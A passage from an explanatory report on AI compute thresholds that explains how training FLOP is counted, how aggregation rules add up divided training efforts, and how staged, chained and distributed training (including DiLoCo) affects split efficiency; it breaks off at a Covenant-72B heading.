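# Splitting a frontier AI training effort to stay below compute limits, and the rules that add the pieces up

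## What a compute limit counts and how a training effort can be divided

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Since 2023, several laws and treaty proposals have used this number to decide which models need oversight. A developer whose model passes a set total, called a compute threshold, may have to notify an authority, run safety tests or, under the strictest proposals, give up the training.

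A compute threshold needs an aggregation rule, which defines which separate pieces of computation to add together before comparing the total with the limit. Large training efforts seldom consist of one unbroken computation on one set of machines. If every piece stays below the limit and nobody adds the pieces up, a model whose total training compute is well above the limit can escape it.

### Counting the operations

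A language model consists of many numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them using text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the forward pass, the computer runs a token through the model to predict the next one. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass of a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

The backward pass then works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. It costs about twice as much. The reason, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that tracks AI trends, is that the computer must make two calculations for every layer: how the error depends on the layer's weights, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass did. That adds 4N, for a total of 6N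 per token, and over D training tokens the compute C comes to:

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave an early statement of this estimate, which is still in use. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives the same 6N and adds a term for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Attention's compute per token grows with the length of the text, but leaving this term out usually changes the result little. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried both versions on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The short formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. An adjustment that does matter is for models that send each token through only part of their network, where N is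 the number of active parameters, the ones the token passes through.

Throughout, this report uses the example of a model with 200 billion active parameters trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13), or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about twice the limit of 10^25 FLOP.

The same total can also come from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

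Peak speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second, and is easy to confuse with total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak close to 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so in practice they achieve only a share of that peak, called utilisation. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, while Epoch AI puts large distributed runs at around 30% to 50%. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need about 58 days to train the example model.

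Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by an average factor of about 1.4. That is small compared with the factor of ten between thresholds, but it could move a piece of training from just below a limit to above it, since 0.9 × 10^25 by one method could be 1.26 × 10^25 by the other.

The methods also need different information. The formula requires the model's size and the amount of training data, which developers often treat as secret, but it can count the operations in a particular stage of training separately. The hardware estimate covers everything the chips did, whatever the purpose, and a data centre operator could help to check it. But when several operators each host part of the work, each one's figures cover only that part.

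### Why regulators count compute

The argument for basing limits on compute begins with scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how a model's performance changes with its size, training data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, and found that it falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when developers choose model size well. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by a little over 3%. Models with lower loss tend to have broader abilities, which tend to give them more ways to do harm, although neither relationship is exact.

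Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe several other practical advantages of using compute. A developer can estimate it cheaply before training starts, while tests of the finished model's abilities have to wait until training ends. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the calculation without seeing the model. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds as an initial filter to decide which models deserve closer examination, and would base the choice of safety measures mostly on other evidence.

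Another advantage claimed for compute limits is that they are hard to circumvent, because a developer who cuts compute will generally end up with a weaker model. Divided training weakens this argument, because a developer can split the work without cutting the total compute, and only the figure recorded for each piece gets smaller.

Compute is also a rougher guide to capability than the scaling laws suggest. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training, meaning the further training and other improvements that follow the main run on text, can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They nevertheless proposed counting only the main run, or pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually took around 1% of its compute. That reason has weakened, since Erben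 and colleagues put post-training at roughly 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They suggest counting all computation that contributes directly to updates of the final model's weights.

Most published figures still use the narrower count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that "training compute" typically means only the final pretraining run, not test runs or later enhancements. Anyone comparing a published figure with a legal limit first has to check that both cover the same work.

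Three thresholds recur in law and in proposals:

- 10^24 FLOP is the limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation.
- 10^25 FLOP is the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its provider.
- 10^26 FLOP appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, and in California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed; the state frontier laws that followed kept the figure.

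The example model exceeds the lower two limits but not the third. Two pieces would be enough to bring each under 10^25 FLOP, but bringing each under 10^24 would take at least twenty. The choice of limit also determines how many models a regulator must deal with. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two had passed 10^26. It forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26.

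None of this lets a regulator check whether a reported number is true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical way to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

### Four ways to divide the work

A developer can divide training over time by training on the first half of the tokens, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights from which training can resume) and continuing later. It can also divide training across sites, so that several data centres train a single model together, each on its own share of the tokens, and exchange updates only occasionally. To divide training across models, it can train two or more separately and then merge their weights. The last way applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns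 from scored attempts at tasks (rollouts). One group of machines generates the rollouts and another uses them to update the weights.

Compute is easiest to count when training is divided in time or across sites. Under C = 6ND, training on half the tokens takes half the compute, so the example splits into two pieces of about 10^25 FLOP. Exact halves would equal the limit, so each piece is assumed below to be slightly smaller. Training two models of 200 billion parameters on half the tokens each and then merging them takes the same total compute by this formula, but it produces a different model from the one a single run would have made.

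In reinforcement learning, generating a model's attempts can take more compute than training on them. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters, while training on it takes about 6N. If the model makes eight attempts for every one that the developer trains on, generation takes 16N per trained token. Most of the work then looks like inference, the ordinary running of a finished model, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold rules, found none that attaches a duty to inference. A rule on training compute therefore has to specify whether generating these attempts counts as training.

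Developers had reasons to do all of this long before any threshold existed. According to Erben and colleagues, hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so developers need to save checkpoints regularly. Meta averaged checkpoints when it trained Llama 3. A company may spread a run over distant sites because no single site has enough power, and it may start from an existing model because starting over would waste money.

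Compute structuring means dividing or arranging computation to stay below a threshold. The term comes from banking, where structuring means splitting a large sum of cash into deposits small enough to avoid a report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) drew the comparison for training workloads divided among data centres or cloud companies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) applied it to newer methods that need less communication between sites. It concludes that these methods make such division considerably more feasible, but that the likelihood of anyone trying it is uncertain.

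Structuring differs from ordinary engineering in its purpose, which can't be determined from a count of operations. Two companies could train in the same two stages and leave the same records, one because it ran out of chips and the other because it wanted to avoid a notification. A regulator can investigate why the work was divided, or add up the pieces regardless of the reason. Adding up the pieces is easier, but it also catches some developers who divided their work for reasons unrelated to the limit.

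### What a divided effort buys

Division may also waste compute. Split efficiency measures how much:

split efficiency = compute of one well-run training run of the same quality ÷ total compute spent on the pieces

A split efficiency of 1 means that dividing the work wastes no compute. Suppose instead that the split efficiency is 0.5 and a developer trains two pieces of just under 10^25 FLOP each. The developer uses just under 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total and gets a model as good as a single run with half that compute, just under 10^25 FLOP, would have produced. The limit already allowed a run of that size, so adding the second piece does not improve the model.

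At a split efficiency of 0.8, the same two pieces are worth 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the limit but below the undivided model. Matching that model would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so three pieces. At 0.5 it would take four, assuming that efficiency does not drop further as pieces are added, which is probably optimistic. In general, k equal pieces are worth more than one only if the split efficiency is above 1/k.

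Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in quality can hide a large amount of wasted compute. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured, a divided effort that ends with a loss only 3.5% higher than the single run's has a split efficiency of about 0.5. That figure is a rough guide, because their exponent dates from 2020 and depends on the text and models they used. A report that a divided run came "close" to the ordinary one is hard to interpret until someone converts the gap into compute.

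There is some reason to expect merging to have a low efficiency. Erben and colleagues observe that when developers combine independently trained models, the compute adds up but the capabilities do not grow in proportion. If that holds at large scale, a developer gains less from a rule that fails to add merged models together than the total compute suggests. Such a failure would matter more for a method with an efficiency near 1, which would give the developer nearly the full benefit of the larger model.

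### Which pieces to add together

An aggregation rule has to name a unit within which all computation counts. Suppose that the developer trains the example model in two equal stages, the first ending in December and the second beginning in January, and spreads each stage evenly over two data centres in different countries. The work then consists of four jobs of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The result depends on the unit:

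| Unit | What goes into one sum | Largest sum in the example | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | One workload on one cluster | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| Run | One continuous stage of training, at all its sites | Just under 10^25 | No |
| Model with its ancestors | Every stage and earlier model that the final weights build on | 2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Developer | All training by one company | 2 × 10^25, plus its other models | Yes |
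| Period | All training by one company in a calendar year | Just under 10^25, if it trains nothing else | No |
| State | All work on this model within one country | Just under 10^25 | No |

Counting compute across a wider unit, such as a whole developer, catches more split training efforts but also includes more unrelated work. A developer-wide total would treat a company that trains twenty modest models the same as one that trains a single large model. Counting only the compute used for a model and the earlier models it was built from avoids this, but it requires knowing what those earlier models were, and one may have come from another company that never published its compute. Heim and Koessler similarly argued that measuring the total again after each round of fine-tuning would be impractical, because downstream developers fine-tune the same pretrained model many times.

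## Training in consecutive stages from saved checkpoints

The simplest way to divide a training effort is to stop at a saved checkpoint and continue later. Whether the developer loses anything by stopping depends on what the checkpoint contains and when in the run it was saved.

### Resuming the same run

Each training step depends on the current weights, the next batch of data, the learning rate and the state of the optimizer. The optimizer is the procedure that turns measured errors into changes to the weights, and the learning rate scales those changes. The usual optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (which show how the weight should change to reduce the error) and one of their squares. A developer who restores all of this gets the step that the original run would have taken next, apart from small rounding differences. Splitting the run adds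 only the time needed to save and reload the files, so the split efficiency is close to 1.

Outsiders can do the same when a developer publishes enough. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a study of how one kind of reasoning develops during pretraining, resumed training two openly released model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. It continued each from the matching place in the original data order and took the learning rates from the released optimizer checkpoints.

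Many companies publish only a model's weights, so anyone who continues the training has to restart the optimizer's averages from zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that one unusually large gradient can then dominate those averages and make the first steps erratic. Developers therefore begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) reset the optimizer between stages on purpose, because users of open models often have to. Without a warm-up the loss briefly jumped, but after 50 billion tokens the warm-up made little difference, which suggests that a missing optimizer state matters little when the second stage is long.

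### When the learning rate has already fallen

The learning rate normally falls towards the end of training, which helps the model settle and lowers its loss. For years most developers used a cosine schedule. After the warm-up, the rate η at step t of a planned T steps is:

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) (1 + cos(πt/T))

The developer has to choose T in advance. A checkpoint from the end of such a run has a very low learning rate, often a tenth of the peak, so it learns slowly from new data. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) gives this inflexibility as the reason large projects have moved to a schedule called warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a final phase that can begin at any time. A developer can stop anywhere in the constant phase and resume later without penalty.

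A model from the constant phase is not yet at its best, however, so a developer who wants to use or sell the first-stage model has to lower the learning rate. *WSM* (2025) points out that anyone who then wants to extend the run must go back to the state before the decay began. Suppose the decay takes up the last 20% of the first stage, as it did for further training in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting frontier models for national use. Going back discards 0.2 × 10^25 of the example's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the split efficiency is about 0.9. *WSM* proposes avoiding this loss by averaging several checkpoints from the constant phase, which produces a finished model and leaves the run untouched.

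### Continuing on different data

A developer who has only the finished weights can't resume from an earlier checkpoint, but can use continued pretraining. This involves raising the learning rate again (re-warming), lowering it a second time (re-decaying) and usually training on new data. The risk is forgetting, because the model gets worse at predicting the old text as it adapts to the new.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested how well this works on models with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters. They first trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English dataset, and then on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English dataset, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. In some runs they replaced part of the new data with old data, a method they call replay. For comparison, they trained models from scratch on a mix of both datasets, using the same total number of tokens.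 The losses below are averages over the old and new data, and lower is better.

| Model and second dataset | Two stages, no replay | Two stages, with replay | One run on both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million, SlimPajama | 2.47 | 2.37 (5% replay) | 2.35 |
| 10 billion, SlimPajama | 1.99 | 1.89 (5% replay) | 1.87 |
| 405 million, German | 2.34 | 1.75 (25% replay) | 1.75 |

Further training on German caused severe forgetting. The small model's loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56 without replay, but only to 2.33 with it.

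The paper presents continued pretraining as a way to save compute, which it is for a company that already owns the first model, because updating the English model takes 300 billion tokens instead of 600 billion. Under a compute threshold that counts both stages, there is no saving, since both routes use 600 billion tokens in total. Because the totals match, the experiment also measures split efficiency fairly directly. After two stages, the 10-billion-parameter model's loss was about 1% higher than after a single run. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues measured, this corresponds to a split efficiency of about 0.8, though it could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 because the published losses are rounded. Each model took about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP in total, nearly 600 times less than the example model, so the result may not hold exactly at that scale.

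Later work suggests that the method also works at larger scale and with more stages. Ibrahim and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which took a checkpoint of its DeepSeek-V2 model from before the decay and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay. The model's coding improved greatly, and it kept most of its language ability. *TiC-LM* (2025) trained models on 114 releases of the web archive Common Crawl, one after another. With suitable learning rates and replay, continued training nearly matched models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less compute. Most of that reduction comes from not repeating old work at every update, so it does not mean that a staged model outperforms a single run of equal size.

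Other results are less favourable. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) found that the more tokens a base model has already seen, the less it gains from each additional token in a second stage. Its base model had only 0.1 billion parameters, but the finding matters because developers now train many models far longer than they used to. *Thomson* reports that continued pretraining damaged the model's ability to handle long texts, but merging and later reinforcement learning largely restored it.

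A change in data is also a poor sign that training of a new model has begun. According to *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), developers increasingly switch to more selective data late in an ordinary training effort. A regulator who treated each change as a new start would count many ordinary runs as several separate ones.

### Composer 2: a chain across two companies

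In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. The launch announcement did not mention that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users noticed references to Kimi and that Cursor confirmed the connection. Moonshot said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

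Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the stages of training that turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first continued its pretraining on a mix dominated by code, mostly on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the sequence length to 256,000 and added a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks followed. The score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, and from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, compared with the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. Cursor's training therefore improved the model a great deal in the areas it targeted, but not much elsewhere.

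A Cursor executive said publicly that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor put its own share of that model's compute at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Converting these shares to FLOP requires an estimate of the base model's compute. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a consultancy's article, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. But Kimi K2.5 itself continues an earlier model, Kimi K2. besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a weaker source, describes a chart from Cursor that assigns 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2 and another 7.5% to Kimi K2.5. If the 15.5 trillion tokens cover only one of these stages, the base took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

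| Model and assumed compute of the base | Moonshot's training | Cursor's training | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, smaller base | 0.3 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2, larger base | 0.6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5, smaller base | 0.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5, larger base | 0.6 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

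These are rough estimates, and it is unclear whether Cursor's shares include the compute for generating rollouts. Still, Moonshot's part stays below 10^25 FLOP in every row, and the whole chain is above it. Cursor's own part of Composer 2 could be above or below that level. There is no sign that either company arranged the work with a threshold in mind.

### The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15%

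Composer shows why a rule should count later training, but counting every later change would include a vast number of small ones. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) report in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that by the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold only if it uses more than 15% of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one round or several combined.

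The cut-off leaves a limited gap, since a model just under 10^25 FLOP could grow to just under 1.15 × 10^25 before anyone had to add up the compute from each stage. It also spares small organisations, because Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 15% of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost more than $15 million.

The evidence for the number itself is thinner. It comes from the "Chinchilla" paper (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), a study of how best to divide compute between model size and data. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in its losses at about 1%, so they took a 2% improvement as the smallest that one could distinguish from noise with 95% confidence. They then assumed that loss falls as compute to the power 0.15, which gives:

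0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Pistillo and Villalobos calculated that a 2% gain needs 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. The result is very sensitive to the scaling law's exponent: with the value of about 0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues, the same gain would take about 50% more compute. The calculation also relies on a scaling law for pretraining, not on fine-tuning experiments. Training on well-chosen data can produce larger gains with less compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

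When fine-tuning usually took very little compute compared with pretraining, only a few unusual cases crossed the 15% threshold. The growth of reinforcement learning has changed that. Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as went into its base model, or 300%, which would count under any plausible threshold. The exact threshold now matters mainly for modest amounts of reinforcement learning. The 2% calculation is least informative in those cases, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks and may improve it without lowering its loss on ordinary text. The 15% rule is easier to defend as a way to limit paperwork than as a measure of when new abilities appear.

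Pistillo and Villalobos also examine model expansion, in which a developer uses a small trained model as part of a larger one and trains the result further. The studies they collect report savings of 20% to 76% compared with training the large model from scratch. If those savings remain after counting the small model's training, the split efficiency is above 1, meaning that splitting the training saves compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold for such models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. However, most of the experiments used small models from several years ago, and the 76% figure comes from an image model. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* found that the gains from a second stage shrink faster with expansion than with ordinary continued pretraining, which makes the largest savings doubtful for today's heavily trained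 models.

### How long a sequence can usefully last

A patient developer might seem able to add stages for years. Epoch AI's "longest training run" argument sets an economic limit on this. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives more time to train, but starting later gives access to better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length L achieves an amount of useful compute proportional to:

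L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's updated estimate puts algorithmic improvement at threefold a year and growth in computing per dollar at 1.35 times a year. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, about 1.4, so the best length is about 0.7 years. Epoch AI gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A run longer than the best length is outperformed by a shorter one that starts later. Frontier training times have grown by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expected them to reach this limit around May 2027.

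Developers may not reason this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentorship programme involving Epoch AI, examined 95 past training runs and found that their chips were 2.54 years old on average. It concludes that the model describes developers' decisions badly, but that the model's upper limits remain plausible. The longest run in the data took six months.

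For the example model, the limit depends on the size of the cluster. On 10,000 H100s the two stages take 29 days each, which leaves the developer ample time to pause between them. On 1,000 H100s they take about 19 months in total, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate. Waiting also makes the first stage less valuable. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, compute used a year ago is worth only a third of the same amount today. Two equal stages a year apart would then have a split efficiency of about 0.67 compared with a single run at the later date. This figure is pessimistic because the second stage can adopt some of the new methods and the developer can move the checkpoint to newer chips. It still suggests that a developer would gain little by spreading one model's training over many years, but waiting a few weeks for a new calendar year loses almost no efficiency.

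### Counting a model together with its ancestors

Since stopping and resuming loses so little, a threshold has to treat consecutive stages as one effort. The rule that does this is simple to write:

cumulative compute = compute of the latest stage + cumulative compute of the checkpoint it started from

The same step then applies to that checkpoint, and so on back to the first random weights. The number and length of pauses in training don't change the total. Composer 2.5's total includes the compute used to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, but not Composer 2, which descends from the same checkpoint but isn't an ancestor of Composer 2.5.

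A company should have the records needed for this if it trained the ancestor itself. When the ancestor is another company's open-weight model, anyone can get the number of parameters from the published weights, but the number of training tokens is known only if the original developer discloses it. This is why the two estimates for Kimi's base differ by a factor of two. A regulator could require developers of open models to publish their cumulative compute, but it may have no authority over a company abroad. It could also assign an estimate to each widely used base model, so that everyone who builds on that model at least uses the same number.

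Counting the compute of a model's ancestors also puts every descendant of an above-threshold model over the threshold, even one that a student fine-tuned for an afternoon. Requiring a minimum share of added compute solves this, such as the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos propose or the one-third that the European Commission's guidelines use for modified models. But successive developers could each stay below the minimum while adding a lot of compute between them. If five companies in turn each added 14% to the compute of the previous company's model, they would nearly double the original total without any of them reaching 15%. Pistillo and Villalobos would count these additions together, which requires someone to know about all of them.

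In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an older "teacher" model rather than starting from its weights. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A rule that only adds up compute across checkpoints would leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating the new model whenever its teacher is above the threshold.

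All of this assumes the regulator knows a model's ancestors. Cloud providers' records may help connect consecutive jobs by one customer, but they would not show training that another company did elsewhere. The public learned of Composer 2's ancestor because users spotted the ancestor's name.

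## One training run spread over distant sites: DiLoCo and Covenant-72B

Data centres that train one model at the same time have to exchange updates throughout the run, unlike those that train it in consecutive stages. Ordinary training methods require them to exchange so much data that developers long kept each large run inside a single data centre.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The standard way to use many chips is data-parallel training. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own share of the batch, the text used in one training step. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights, so the copies remain identical. This happens at every step, so no group can get far ahead of the others.

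A gradient contains one number per weight. For the example model of 200 billion parameters, that is 400 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, assuming every parameter is active. If each step uses 16.7 million tokens, the run takes a million steps, and each step lasts about five seconds on 10,000 H100s. Two sites with half the chips each would have to send each other 400 gigabytes every five seconds, which requires a link of 640 gigabits per second in each direction. Home internet connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. At that speed, one exchange would take almost 15 hours.

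Slow links between sites leave chips idle. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan give the example of a training step that takes 4 seconds to compute, followed by a 60-second exchange of updates, so the chips work only 6.25% of the time. If the sites exchanged updates once every 500 steps instead, the chips would work 97% of the time. But exchanging updates less often without changing anything else lets the sites' copies of the model diverge, and the resulting model is much worse.

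### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a method for limiting the damage from this drift, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe one round of it for M sites:

1. All sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary "inner" optimizer and without contacting the others. Site m ends up with weights θ_m.
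3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved: Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site receives the new weights and starts the next round, keeping its inner optimizer's running averages.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting this from 1.00 gives 0.92, the same as averaging the two sites' weights. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the weight, the new value may be below 0.92. Momentum produced much better models than plain averaging did.

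Exchanging updates every H steps cuts the total data sent by a factor of H. Over the example's million steps, each site would send 400 petabytes with data-parallel training, about 13 with H = 30 and 4 with H = 100. The required link speed falls by less than a factor of H, because in the original method all of the data moves at once while the chips wait. Charles and colleagues simulated this for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required a link of 324 gigabits per second with data-parallel training, 34 with H = 100 and 13 with H = 300.

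DiLoCo saves communication, not computation. The total is still 6ND, and the outer optimizer adds only a few operations per weight in each round.

### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different steps, while training continues during the transfer. The sites still exchange every weight once per round, but the traffic is spread out, so they no longer need a fast link for short bursts. They can also send each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the data by another factor of four.

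The sites still had to keep in step, so one broken machine could hold up all of them. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In their system, each site trains at its own speed and reports to a central program called the syncer. The syncer can update a fragment of the model once a minimum number of sites have reported, which can be just one, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more tokens. A site that fails can copy the current state from another site and rejoin.

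The team tested this by simulating failures during real training runs. They assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails roughly every 26 seconds. With eight sites, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a data-parallel system that can also continue with fewer chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 with the data-parallel system under the same failures.

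Sites can also join for only part of a run. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues began with four sites and temporarily raised the number to as many as 16, which cut training time by 38% without changing the total compute. They also combined two types of Google's TPU chips in one run. Spare capacity in many places can therefore be used for training, and a site that joined for a week would have only a little compute to report.

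### How much quality is lost as sites multiply

Charles and colleagues made the most careful comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary training. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies, adjusting the settings separately for each combination. They used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, with up to four copies. Every model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, and the copies synchronised every 30 steps.

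At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 0.1% lower than with data-parallel training for two copies, 0.3% higher for four and 1.1% higher for eight. Converting these gaps into split efficiency requires knowing how loss falls with compute. In the data-parallel runs, loss fell as model size to the power 0.095. Because the number of tokens grew in proportion to the size, compute grew as the square of the size, so loss fell as compute to the power 0.048. This is close to the 0.05 of Kaplan and colleagues. The split efficiencies are then:

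| Model size | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 550 million | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2.4 billion | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 billion | 1.04 | 0.94 | Not trained |

Efficiency falls as the number of copies grows, but less so for larger models. The values above 1 come from the outer optimizer rather than from any benefit of distance. It helps even when there is nothing to synchronise, so DiLoCo with a single copy also beat data-parallel training. Compared with single-copy DiLoCo, the 10-billion-parameter model had an efficiency of about 1.0 with two copies and 0.9 with four, while the 2.4-billion-parameter model had an efficiency of 0.74 with eight.

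Averaging the changes from many copies shrinks them, because they point in almost unrelated directions. Douillard, Rush and colleagues explain that the average of M changes of equal length is only 1/√M as long, so the average of 16 is a quarter of the length of each. They averaged length and direction separately to correct for this. With 16 sites, the correction raised a small model's average text score from 52.7 to 54.5, but quality was still slightly worse than with eight sites. They expect larger models and longer training to reduce the gap.

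It's less certain that the penalty from splitting the training would disappear for a model as large as the example. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models predict that four copies should overtake data-parallel training at about 4 billion parameters. But in the actual run at 10 billion, four copies were still 0.3% behind, about the same as at 2.4 billion. This may be because nobody had tuned the settings for the 10-billion-parameter model. The curves predicted loss to within a few per cent, which is not accurate enough when a 1% difference in loss corresponds to about a fifth of the compute. The example model has 20 times as many parameters as the largest one tested, and its training takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

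Longer training and less frequent exchanges seem to be smaller problems. Charles and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as many tokens per parameter, and DiLoCo's performance relative to data-parallel training hardly changed. Loss rose as they increased the interval between exchanges to 300 steps, but less so for larger models.

Even at the lower efficiency estimates, a developer would keep most of the benefit of the combined compute. If a rule limited each site to 10^25 FLOP and an efficiency of 0.9 held at that scale, four sites just below the limit could train a model equivalent to one trained with about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at a single site. Eight sites at an efficiency of 0.74 would reach the equivalent of about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

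### Covenant-72B: training with strangers over the internet

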